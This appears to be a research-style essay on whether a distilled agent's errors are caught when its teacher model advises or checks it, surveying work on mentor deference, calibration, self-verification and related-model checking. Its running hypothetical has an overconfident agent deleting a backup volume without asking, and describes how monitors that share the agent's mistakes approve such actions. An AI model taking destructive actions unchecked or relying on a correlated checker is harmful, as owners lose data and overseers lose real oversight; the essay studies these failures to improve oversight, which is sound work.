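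The choice of models can also matter a great deal. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how models' responses drifted on 62 tasks. The drift patterns of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.12.

The server company's example looks different with these figures in place of random mistakes. The table below uses the RewardBench correlations and assumes that two wrong answers match 60% of the time, as on HELM. It also assumes that the open-weight model is wrong twice as often as the others. The figures come from different tests, so the results are only rough:

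| Checker | Checker's error rate | Student's mistakes passed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10% | 70 | 20 |
| Frontier model from another company | 10% | about 36 | about 40 |
| Open-weight model | 20% | about 24 | about 160 |
| Checker with random mistakes | 10% | about 4 | about 85 |

Replacing the teacher with an equally accurate model from another company would roughly halve the number of mistakes that get through. Approval from that model would multiply the odds that the student is right by about 4, compared with 2.1 for the teacher and 36 for the checker that makes random mistakes. The open-weight model would let even fewer mistakes through despite being less accurate, but more than half of its objections would be false alarms.

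## Does asking for help when unsure still protect an agent taught by its helper?

Sending every command to an advisor is slow and expensive, so some agents ask only when they are unsure. An agent that acts alone only where it knows what its advisor would do, and asks everywhere else, should do about as well as the advisor. Researchers, who usually call the advisor a mentor, have proved several versions of this claim. The proofs can still hold when the mentor is also the agent's teacher, but then they guarantee only the teacher's level of safety. In practice, a distilled agent can be less safe than its teacher because it may be too confident to ask for help.

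### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent assigns a probability to each world it considers possible. At every step, it keeps the most probable worlds, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%, and ignores the rest. It rates each plan by the plan's lowest expected reward across the worlds it kept, and Y is the highest of these ratings.

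The agent then draws one possible world and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to its beliefs. Let X be the reward it would expect in that world with the mentor in charge. It defers if

$$X > Y + Z \quad\text{or}\quad Y = 0$$

where Z is a new positive random number each time. The first condition applies when the mentor might do much better, and the second when every plan could fail completely.

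Suppose the server company built its agent this way. The agent gives an unattached volume a 90% chance of being a leftover and a 10% chance of holding backups. Deleting the volume is worth 0.8 if it is a leftover and 0 if it holds backups, while leaving the disk full is worth 0 either way. With β at 95%, the agent has to consider both worlds, so Y is 0 and it asks. If the large model's examples have raised the probability of a leftover to 99%, the agent ignores the world where the volume holds backups. Y is then 0.8, and the agent will almost always delete the volume without asking.

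Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's expected reward at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward ½, and the agent learns to pick the better one more than half the time. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's real policy, and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum.

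A second result covers disasters that nobody has described to the agent. Let E be any event that a program can recognise within a fixed computing budget. One of the worlds on the agent's list is identical to the real one until E happens, after which it pays nothing forever. No experience can rule out this world before E happens. If β is high enough, the agent therefore expects nothing from causing E, and it either chooses another plan or defers. Writing w<sub>E</sub> for the probability the agent gave this world at the start,

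$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \ge 1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

With β at 99.9% and w<sub>E</sub> at 1%, the probability is at least 90%. But the mentor can still cause E when the agent defers, so the result protects against a disaster only if the mentor would never cause it.

### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the list of possible worlds, which is rarely practical to compute. Let p<sub>t</sub>(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action. The chance of surviving all T decisions is a product, and the agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor:

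$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x_t, a_t)$$

The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. Two assumptions make this possible. The first, local generalisation, is that the mentor's action in a similar situation x′ would be nearly as safe here as the mentor's action for x itself:

$$|p_t(x, m(x)) - p_t(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

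The second condition is that the agent knows a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Without such a limit, an agent that asks for help with an ever smaller share of its decisions will in some cases almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, raises the weights of policies that match the mentor's answers, and uses the weights to choose which policy to follow. The agent asks the mentor at random with a fixed probability. It also asks when the mentor has never answered with the action it is considering in a similar enough situation. If n numbers describe each situation, the regret after T decisions shrinks roughly as T<sup>−1/(2n+1)</sup>, and the share of decisions on which the agent asks also goes to zero. Both fall slowly, and with n = 10, halving the regret takes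 about 2 million times as many decisions.

Plaut and colleagues point out that the meaning of the bound depends on the quality of the mentor. A mentor with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each of 1,000 decisions has only a 37% chance of avoiding it on all of them, and an agent with no regret may do no better. They suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

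### Later versions

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to cases where an action can permanently change what the agent faces next. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and follows its own path, so the comparison includes losses that result from the agent putting itself in a bad position. Their agent starts with no data. Every distilled student starts with a set of examples, and they leave agents of that kind to future work.

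In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 but believes they could fall to a large negative number. Once it regularly earns high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor when its expected reward drops too low, and also at random times that become rarer. There can be several mentors, including "trusted AI policies". The agent's performance approaches that of the best mentor, but its safety guarantee against an event lasts only until any one of the mentors causes that event. The server company could therefore improve the performance guarantee by adding an unrelated mentor alongside the large model, but to improve the safety guarantee it would have to remove the large model.

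Cohen, Hutter and two co-authors apply pessimism to imitation in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). An ordinary imitator has to guess what to do in situations its examples don't cover. With high probability, a pessimistic imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would, and it asks for help when it has too little information to choose an action within that limit. Such an agent would make few errors in imitating the demonstrator, but it could still copy any mistake that the demonstrator makes regularly.

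### The assumptions when the mentor is the teacher

Local generalisation holds easily for an inherited error, because the assumption compares the mentor's actions with each other and not with the right action. The large model would delete an unattached volume at both an imaginary company and the real one, so the difference in safety between the two actions is zero. The regret bound has the same weakness. If the large model is certain to delete the only backups eventually, the mentor's product is zero, so even an agent that deletes everything has no regret.

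The teacher's examples affect the pessimistic agent through w<sub>E</sub>. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial run of mentor-led actions would strengthen their bound by making the agent surer of the true world. But if E happens during those actions and the rewards continue, the agent learns that E is harmless. The worked examples teach this dozens of times for "delete an unattached volume". A narrower event, such as deleting a volume named "nightly-backup", may still be new, in which case the ideal agent would treat it as a risk too and defer to the large model, which would delete the volume. If nobody noticed the loss and the rewards continued, the agent would have no reason left to avoid deleting backups itself.

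Plaut and colleagues also assume in their proofs that the agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. The problem is harder for an agent trained by a large model, because it learned from that model what to pay attention to. If the model ignores volume names, the agent may mistake a backup volume for another leftover.

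The server company's arrangement also differs from all these proofs because the large model reviews an action the agent has already chosen, whereas the mentor in the proofs chooses the action itself. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that it would never have begun itself. The company could match the proofs more closely by asking the large model what it would do next before showing it the agent's proposal.

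An agent without a reliable mentor could do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove that this can work if doing nothing is always safe and the agent's existing policy does well in familiar situations. An inherited error can break the second condition, because the agent is then wrong about something it has seen many times. The first condition is doubtful too, because if an agent running a server does nothing while the disk fills up, the server eventually stops.

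### Does a student inherit its teacher's confidence?

Real agents don't keep lists of possible worlds, so a simple way to build in deference is to have the agent ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. This works best if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that when it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time.

A student model's confidence can measure how well it predicts its teacher rather than how likely it is to be correct. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), language models that learned only from their teacher's first choice of each token were calibrated to that choice. When such a student gives a token a probability of 90%, the token is the teacher's first choice about 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct. Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities were not calibrated to its first choice. An agent trained only on its teacher's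 first choices would be unsure where it can't predict its teacher, which is where it is likely to make mistakes of its own, but it would be sure of the mistakes it copied.

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. It also tried a different source of training labels, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activations:

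| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student of the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The first student was overconfident by about 21 points and the second by 6. The teacher's activations evidently contained better information about its uncertainty than its answers did, and ordinary distillation did not pass that information on.

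*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) supports the idea that the labels matter most. It compares versions of Qwen3-14B that differed only in the source of their confidence labels: a probe, the share of repeated attempts that gave the same answer, or the model's own stated score. The labels determined each student's pattern of confidence, including on subjects outside its training. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports more hopeful results for image classifiers. Well-calibrated teachers had well-calibrated students, and training on blends of two images partly corrected the influence of an overconfident teacher.

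On-policy distillation can make an agent's confidence almost useless for deciding when to ask for help. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the teacher is the same model as the student but also sees extra information, such as an expert's demonstration. The student learns to sound as sure as the teacher without having that information. On tasks that use software tools, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.6%, while its accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.6%. The chance that a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 39.6% to 8.5%, so no confidence threshold would make such an agent ask for help at the right times.

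The other results were mixed. Across two models and two kinds of task, this ranking measure fell in two cases and rose in two. The paper describes the training as making overconfidence worse, but in its figures the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed every time, because accuracy rose faster than confidence. A larger teacher without extra information might have a different effect.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also found a way to reduce this overconfidence. They had the student attempt each question several times, then trained it to state the share it got right as its confidence. Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the tool tasks fell to 69.9%, close to its accuracy of 70.6%. The method requires a way to check answers, which the server company lacks. They suggest a substitute based on the teacher for such cases, but this would presumably leave the agent confident about inherited errors.

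None of these experiments shows what happens when a small agent works through a long task. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), whether calibration transfers to smaller student agents "remains largely untested". By the survey's reasoning, if a developer sets the threshold for asking by studying the teacher's work, the student will ask too rarely in situations that only the teacher can handle.

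### What deference still catches

The best argument for deference is that most of a weak agent's mistakes may be slips, which its teacher would not make. If an agent is wrong on 300 of 1,000 decisions and its teacher is wrong on 100, the teacher is right on at least 200 of the decisions the agent gets wrong. Asking the teacher could therefore remove at least two-thirds of the agent's mistakes. The agent's confidence only needs to track the teacher's likely answer, because the agent only has to recognize when it is unsure what the teacher would do.

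The teacher is also likely to do better in situations the training examples never covered, because it is larger and has usually been trained on much more text. Haiku's higher score with Anthropic's advisor tool shows that a small model can at least sometimes recognise when it needs help.

### Four decisions at the server company

Suppose the company drops its rule about irreversible commands and has the agent ask only when its confidence is below 90%.

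1. **A slip.** The agent has to delete one of two volumes with similar names. It is 55% confident in its choice, so it asks, and the large model points out that it has picked the wrong one.
2. **An unfamiliar fault.** A drive fails in a storage array, which none of the worked examples covered. The agent is torn between several commands and asks. The large model knows the repair procedure and explains it.
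3. **An inherited error without a question.** The agent finds an unattached volume and is 98% confident that it should delete it. It doesn't ask, and the backups are gone.
4. **An inherited error with a question.** This time the name "nightly-backup" lowers the agent's confidence to 70%, so it asks. The large model replies that the volume is unattached and approves the deletion. The log now shows that the agent checked first, which makes the decision look more careful than it was.

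The company's original rule turns the third case into the fourth. It ensures that the agent asks for help, but not that it gets a better answer. Replacing the large model with an unrelated advisor might improve the answers, but only when the agent asks.

The invented student that was wrong on 152 of 1,000 decisions shows how the two failures combine. It copied 70 of its mistakes from the teacher, while the other 82 differed from the teacher's answer. Suppose it is unsure about 60% of the 82 but only 10% of the 70. The table shows how many mistakes each arrangement would catch:

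| Arrangement | Other mistakes caught (of 82) | Copied mistakes caught (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the teacher when unsure | 49 | 0 |
| Asks the teacher every time | 82 | 0 |
| Asks an unrelated advisor when unsure | 48 | 7 |
| Asks an unrelated advisor every time | 80 | 68 |

Either change alone catches few or none of the copied mistakes, but the two together catch nearly all of them. The unrelated advisor here makes its mistakes at random, so a real unrelated advisor would catch fewer.

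If asking every time costs too much, the company could have the agent ask at random, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm does, and send those questions to the unrelated advisor. Checking a random 20% of the decisions the agent is sure about would raise the number of copied mistakes caught from 7 to about 19. If many of the 70 copied mistakes come from one habit, the advisor's first objection could be enough to reveal it.

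## Can a model catch, by checking, a mistake it would make itself?

In the 1,000-decision example, the teacher passed 70 of the student's mistakes because it checked each case by solving it again and made the same mistake. But an advisor can check an answer without redoing the work. On some tasks this catches many of the mistakes the advisor would make itself, and on others almost none.

In a four-by-four Sudoku, every row, column and two-by-two block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Filling in the grid may take several false starts, but checking a finished one takes only twelve simple comparisons. Someone who couldn't have solved it can still spot a row with two 3s. But if you answer from memory that two countries signed a treaty in 1821, and someone asks you to check, you can only consult the same memory.

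The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic gaps. Sudoku has a computational gap, and the treaty question has a factual one, if it has a gap. A reader who can recognise good prose but can't write it shows an aesthetic gap.

### Measuring the gap

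Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap by how much a model's answers improve when a checker filters them. A model f writes many answers to each question, and a checker g scores them. A rule w turns each score û<sub>g</sub> into a weight, which in the simplest case is 1 for answers to keep and 0 for answers to discard. If J is the average quality of a set of answers, then

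$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

where f[w(û<sub>g</sub>)] stands for the model's answers after the filter. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap. For each question x, it divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible, then averages over questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{J_x\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}\right]$$

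Here U<sub>max</sub> is the best possible score.

Suppose the large model answers one question about a volume 100 times and is right 80 times. It then judges its own answers, keeping 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. That leaves 72 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85.7%, a gap of 5.7 points and a relative gap of 5.7/20, or 29%. The filter has multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which is the likelihood ratio that Goldman uses to value a second opinion. The gap is positive whenever the model keeps right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, even if it keeps most of the wrong ones. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar result, that models can benefit from checking their own reasoning even when the checking is weak, as long as its error rates stay within certain bounds.

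The gap doesn't require two different models, so it is the protection that remains when the agent is a perfect copy of its advisor. In the earlier example, the copy made all of the teacher's 100 mistakes, and the teacher passed every one. Suppose the teacher could instead catch 40% of its own mistakes by checking, while also rejecting 5% of right answers. It would then pass 60 mistakes and 855 right answers, and its approval would raise the odds that the copy is right from 9:1 to about 14:1. With the original student, a teacher with the same ability would pass 42 of the 70 shared mistakes.

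If the teacher checks by solving the problem again and always gets the same result, it accepts everything the copy proposes and the gap is zero. If the teacher's answers vary, checking improves accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others. Suppose each question has two possible answers, keep or delete, and the teacher accepts an answer only if a fresh attempt matches it. On a question that both models get right 80% of the time, the teacher accepts 64 right answers and 4 wrong ones out of 100, so accuracy among accepted answers rises to 94%. If they get it right only 20% of the time, those counts are reversed and accuracy falls to 6%. Solving again favours the model's most common answer, so it removes random mistakes but reinforces systematic ones, which are the kind a student is most likely to copy.

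The filter selects among answers to the same question, so it has no better answer to choose if the model always gives the same wrong one. An advisor acting as a safety check can reject that answer and leave the decision to a person, but this definition doesn't count that.

### Where Song and colleagues found a gap

Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. Depending on the version of the test, it labelled answers "Correct" or "Incorrect", explained its reasons and gave a score, or compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

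On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained little or nothing from judging their own answers. Among larger models, when they explained their scores, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in their original training. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Two other tasks gave very different results for the Qwen-2 models:

| Weights | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
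|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 points | 2.1% | −0.07 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 points | 8.8% | 16.99 points |

Song and colleagues had expected checking to help little with trivia, because a model that never learned a fact can't use it to check an answer. They were more surprised that only the largest models could check Sudoku well enough to benefit, even though the puzzles were just four-by-four. They suggest that most models had seen plenty of mathematics checking in training but little Sudoku checking. An advisor that can't carry out a check gives no protection, even if the task is easy to check in principle.

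Models also judged each other's answers. The gap was wider for larger judges and narrower for larger writers, whose mistakes were harder to detect. A large teacher checking a small student is therefore a favourable case, but some of that advantage must come from catching mistakes that the teacher would never make itself.

The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers. The range of answers narrowed too, possibly because the models settled on wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong. Something similar could happen at the server company if the large model filters its own worked examples, because the mistakes left for it to check later would mostly be ones it can't recognise.

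Checking in several ways helps a little. The gap was 3.7 points when an answer had to pass three kinds of judgement by the largest Qwen-2 model, compared with 2.5 points when it had to pass only the best single kind.

### Recognising facts that a model can't recall

Davidson and colleagues have since found that models can be substantially better at recognising facts than at recalling them. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and at each stage asked the models to state the facts and to judge statements about them. Every model learned to recognise a fact before it could recall it. The gap usually closed with more training on the same facts, then reopened when the models were trained on unrelated ones.

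The same thing happens in much larger models with facts they have only partly learned. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the final score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time.

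This doesn't fully contradict the earlier trivia result. GPT-5.4 judged wrong scores that the researchers supplied, whereas Song and colleagues' models judged their own answers. A model's own wrong answers already seem plausible to it, so they are probably harder for it to reject. The errors an agent inherits from its advisor also seem plausible to that advisor.

Davidson and colleagues also found a wider gap in smaller models from the GPT and Gemini families, which they treat as distilled versions of the larger ones. But these models were better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones, so a developer who saves money by using a distilled advisor may get one that approves too readily.

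Davidson and colleagues also found that when they changed the answer to an invented fact and retrained the models, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one as true. If the developer of the large model discovers its deletion habit and trains it on examples that keep unattached volumes, the model might stop proposing deletions but still approve them when an agent trained on the old examples asks. A habit may behave differently from a single invented fact, but the developer can test for this by asking the corrected model both to propose a command and to approve a deletion.

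### Can models correct themselves?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that when a model reviewed its answers without outside help, it usually made them worse. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the answer key to tell the model when to stop. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%.

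A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no successful self-correction on general tasks when the feedback came only from prompting a model. It found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, with large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few tasks unusually well suited to checking. Similarly, in the comparisons collected in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), self-correction often lowered scores, while feedback from a stronger source or a sound checker raised them every time.

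Models miss their own mistakes partly because they treat their own text differently. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical mistakes either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. On average, 14 open-weight models were 64.5% less likely to correct a mistake in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference. An advisor that receives the agent's work in a separate conversation should avoid this problem, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a fresh session for the same reason.

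However, those mistakes mostly came from other sources. When Tsui took mistakes the models had actually made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

The results look more consistent when sorted by task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on SAT puzzles, which require setting each variable to true or false so that every part of a logical formula holds. Like Sudoku, these puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. Self-correction removed about two-thirds of the mistakes on average, and it made a right answer wrong on at most 2.1% of puzzles. On expert multiple-choice questions, the gains were only 1 to 7 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 11 of every 100 such questions right. When it reviewed its answers, it changed 8.5 of those 11 to wrong answers and corrected 11 others,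 which looks more like guessing again than checking.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows how a model can repair many mistakes and still end up with a lower score. If a model's accuracy is a, and a review repairs a share r of its wrong answers but spoils a share h of its right ones, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

When Llama-3.1-70B reviewed its own answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its answers had initially been right. Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

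In a safety check, where a person can settle the objections, the server company might think catching 35% of wrong commands is worth false alarms on 5.4% of right ones. The same result can therefore be evidence against self-correction but in favour of checking.

These figures allow a comparison with the invented teacher that finds 40% of its own mistakes:

| Type of check | Own mistakes found | Remaining from the 70 |
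|---|---|---|
| Solving again with the same result | 0% | 70 |
| Real mistakes in Tsui's tests | 4–11% | 62–67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | 35% | 46 |
| Invented teacher | 40% | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on SAT puzzles | 74% | 18 |

Most of these figures count only mistakes that the model replaced with the right answer. On questions with many possible answers, an advisor might notice more mistakes than it can correct. But none of the studies selected mistakes that a model makes consistently, and those are probably harder to find.

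### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

An advisor's written comments may leave out information it has about a mistake. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to write summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. When someone had deliberately written a misleading summary, reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's descriptions, compared with 27% without them.

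Saunders and colleagues then compared the model's three abilities on the same scale:

- **Generation.** They measured the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination.** The model wrote two answers and kept the one it considered less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique.** The model wrote two answers and criticised both. They kept the one whose criticism a person judged to be less serious.

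On summaries, choosing answers by the model's own judgement gave better results than choosing them by its written criticisms, and this difference didn't shrink in larger models. The same was true of 3-SAT, a form of the logic puzzle described above. On addition and reading comprehension, choosing by the written criticisms gave better results.

The model may not have understood the flaws it failed to describe. Saunders and colleagues suggest it could recognise a particular writer's style and predict a poor summary from that alone. The models were also from 2022 and had learned only by imitating people, so the difference may be smaller now.

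The server company could still use the idea with little extra work. It could record the probability its advisor assigns to a command being faulty, along with the written verdict, and send doubtful cases to a person. The advisor might give a deletion a 35% chance of being a mistake even if it can't produce a reason. The method won't help if the advisor classifies unattached volumes as leftovers with high confidence.

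### More time and more copies

Another way to make a checker better than the agent it checks is to give it more resources. Paul Christiano's proposal of iterated distillation and amplification builds a whole training method on this idea. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes it roughly as follows:

1. A model learns to imitate a person.
2. The person uses many copies of the model as assistants, dividing hard problems among them. This team makes better decisions than the person or the model could alone.
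3. A new model learns to imitate the team, at a much lower cost per decision.
4. The person forms a stronger team with copies of the new model, and the process repeats.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version in which the team also oversees the model that is learning to imitate it. This is the same loop as the server company's, except that the teacher is a team of copies of the student, led by a person and given more time.

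*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. But a fixed program took the place of the human overseer and always divided the questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the overseer had a misconception.

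Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a version of that problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagines a neural network that plays Go somewhat better when it runs for longer. Training a second network to imitate the longer run, and then running that one for longer still, won't improve play indefinitely, because the only test of a move is the evaluation the network eventually settles on. By the same reasoning, a hundred copies of the large model that all mistake unattached volumes for leftovers will agree to delete the backups, however long they deliberate.

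Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he replies that people who think for long enough will reach good enough answers to the questions we face. He also wants the overseer to be smarter than the agent and to have some insight into how the agent reached its decision, for example through shared weights. Yudkowsky agrees that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano would ease the difficulty, but he doubts that the practical version, built from weaker agents that each work for a day, would. Christiano's reply is even weaker for the server company, because its advisor has no person coordinating the copies.

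Experiments so far suggest that extra thought often fails to correct a model's original mistake. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models attempted an open-ended task and then reflected on what had gone wrong. Their scores improved, but in 85% of 567 attempts they repeated the same type of failure. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that, in models trained to reason at length, later reflections mostly confirmed the first answer. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning made OpenAI's models more willing to accept both true and false statements.

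Extra effort is more likely to help when it brings in evidence that the misconception doesn't affect. If one copy of the large model lists the volume's contents, a second copy may recognise last night's backup files, because the misconception is about unattached volumes, not backup files. But a large model that is sure the volume is a leftover has little reason to ask for the list, which is an argument for letting a person decide how to divide the question.

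### Which decisions are like Sudoku?

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), checkers that are accurate, cheap and hard to fool exist only where formal rules apply, as in mathematical proofs, running programs and games. Some of an agent's decisions come close to this, and others depend on what the advisor happens to know:

| Question for the advisor | How to check | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
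| Is this configuration file valid? | Run it through the program that reads it | Sudoku |
| Does the changed program pass its tests? | Run the tests | Sudoku |
| Will deleting these files free 40 gigabytes? | Add up their sizes | Sudoku |
| What does this option do in this version? | Remember it, or read the manual | Recall |
| Does this company keep backups on unattached volumes? | Know the company | Recall |
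| Did the user agree to this? | Interpret the user's instructions | Recall |

Even the checks in the first three rows have limits. A program can pass all its tests and still delete the wrong volume if nobody wrote a test for that. An advisor without tools of its own, like Anthropic's, also has to rely on the results the agent sends it.

The company can make some recall questions easier to check by requiring evidence with each request. For a proposed deletion, it could require the agent to list the volume's files, the time of the last change and any scheduled job that writes to the volume. The advisor would then only have to notice that, say, a backup program wrote to the volume at 2 a.m. that day, and an ordinary script could check for this without the advisor.

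## Do models overlook wrong answers from themselves and their relatives?

They usually do. A model is more likely to approve a wrong answer if it wrote the answer itself, and often if a close relative did, even when it is given good evidence. Most of the experiments behind this finding test identical models or models from one family, and very few test a teacher on its own student's work.

### Verifier gain

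A checker that approves everything from a solver that is right 90% of the time is itself right 90% of the time, and useless. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measure how much better the approved answers are than the solver's answers in general. They call this verifier gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - a, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F}$$

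Here a is the solver's accuracy, T is the share of right answers that the checker approves, and F is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it approves. Precision is the share of approved answers that are right. For the invented student and its 1,000 decisions, the figures are:

| Checker and student | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
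| Teacher, original student | 828 | 70 | 92.2% | 7.4 points |
| Unrelated checker, original student | 763 | 3.8 | 99.5% | 14.7 points |
| Teacher, perfect copy | 900 | 100 | 90.0% | 0 points |

Unlike the generation-verification gap, this measure credits a checker for rejecting the only answer a solver gives. But it doesn't show the harm from false alarms. The unrelated checker's 14.7 points came with 85 objections to correct answers.

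Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 solver-checker pairs, letting each solver try again until the checker approved an answer. The gain they calculated predicted the real improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

The full study covers 37 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek series. The nine problem sets range from logic puzzles and competition mathematics to general knowledge and graduate-level science. The checker was given the question and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and gave a verdict. Lu and colleagues compared how models checked their own answers, answers from others in their family, and answers from other families.

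Self-checking produced the smallest gains, and checking other families produced the largest. For the strongest series, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-checking was close to zero. Models that were better at solving the problems also approved more of the wrong answers from themselves and their relatives, but slightly fewer from other families. Extra training in reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy by 35.4% on average and made the models better at checking other families, but they also approved more of their own mistakes.

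Differences in solver strength may explain part of this pattern. When a strong model checks models from other families, many of them are weaker than it is, so they make more mistakes, and probably more obvious ones, than it makes itself. The averages that Lu and colleagues report don't separate this effect from the effect of the models being related.

Lu and colleagues also tested similarity directly. They converted each model's written solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how alike two models' lists were. Checkers approved more wrong answers when their solutions were more similar to the solver's, whether or not the two models came from the same family. The gain also fell significantly as similarity rose between models from different families, but within families it was too small to show a clear trend.

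Gains were higher in mathematics, Sudoku and 3-SAT than in general knowledge and science, which fits Song and colleagues' results. Matrix products were also hard to check, because the obvious way to check one is to compute it again. Gains were larger on easier problems when models checked answers from related or unrelated models, but not when they checked their own.

### Four students of one teacher

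The DeepSeek family in this study is four R1-Distill-Qwen models. DeepSeek made them by training Qwen models of different sizes on answers written by its much larger model R1, so all four are students of the same teacher. Lu and colleagues did not test R1 itself as a checker, so their results show how students of the same teacher check each other, which is similar but not identical to the server company's arrangement.

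These four models gained little from checking each other and even less from checking themselves, and the larger ones often approved more of their siblings' mistakes. A teacher might be a worse checker still, because it can share more mistakes with a student than two students share with each other. Suppose two students each repeat 70 of their teacher's 100 mistakes. Each shares all 70 with the teacher, but if they copied them at random, they would share only about 49 with each other. Students tend to copy the same systematic mistakes, so they probably share more than 49.

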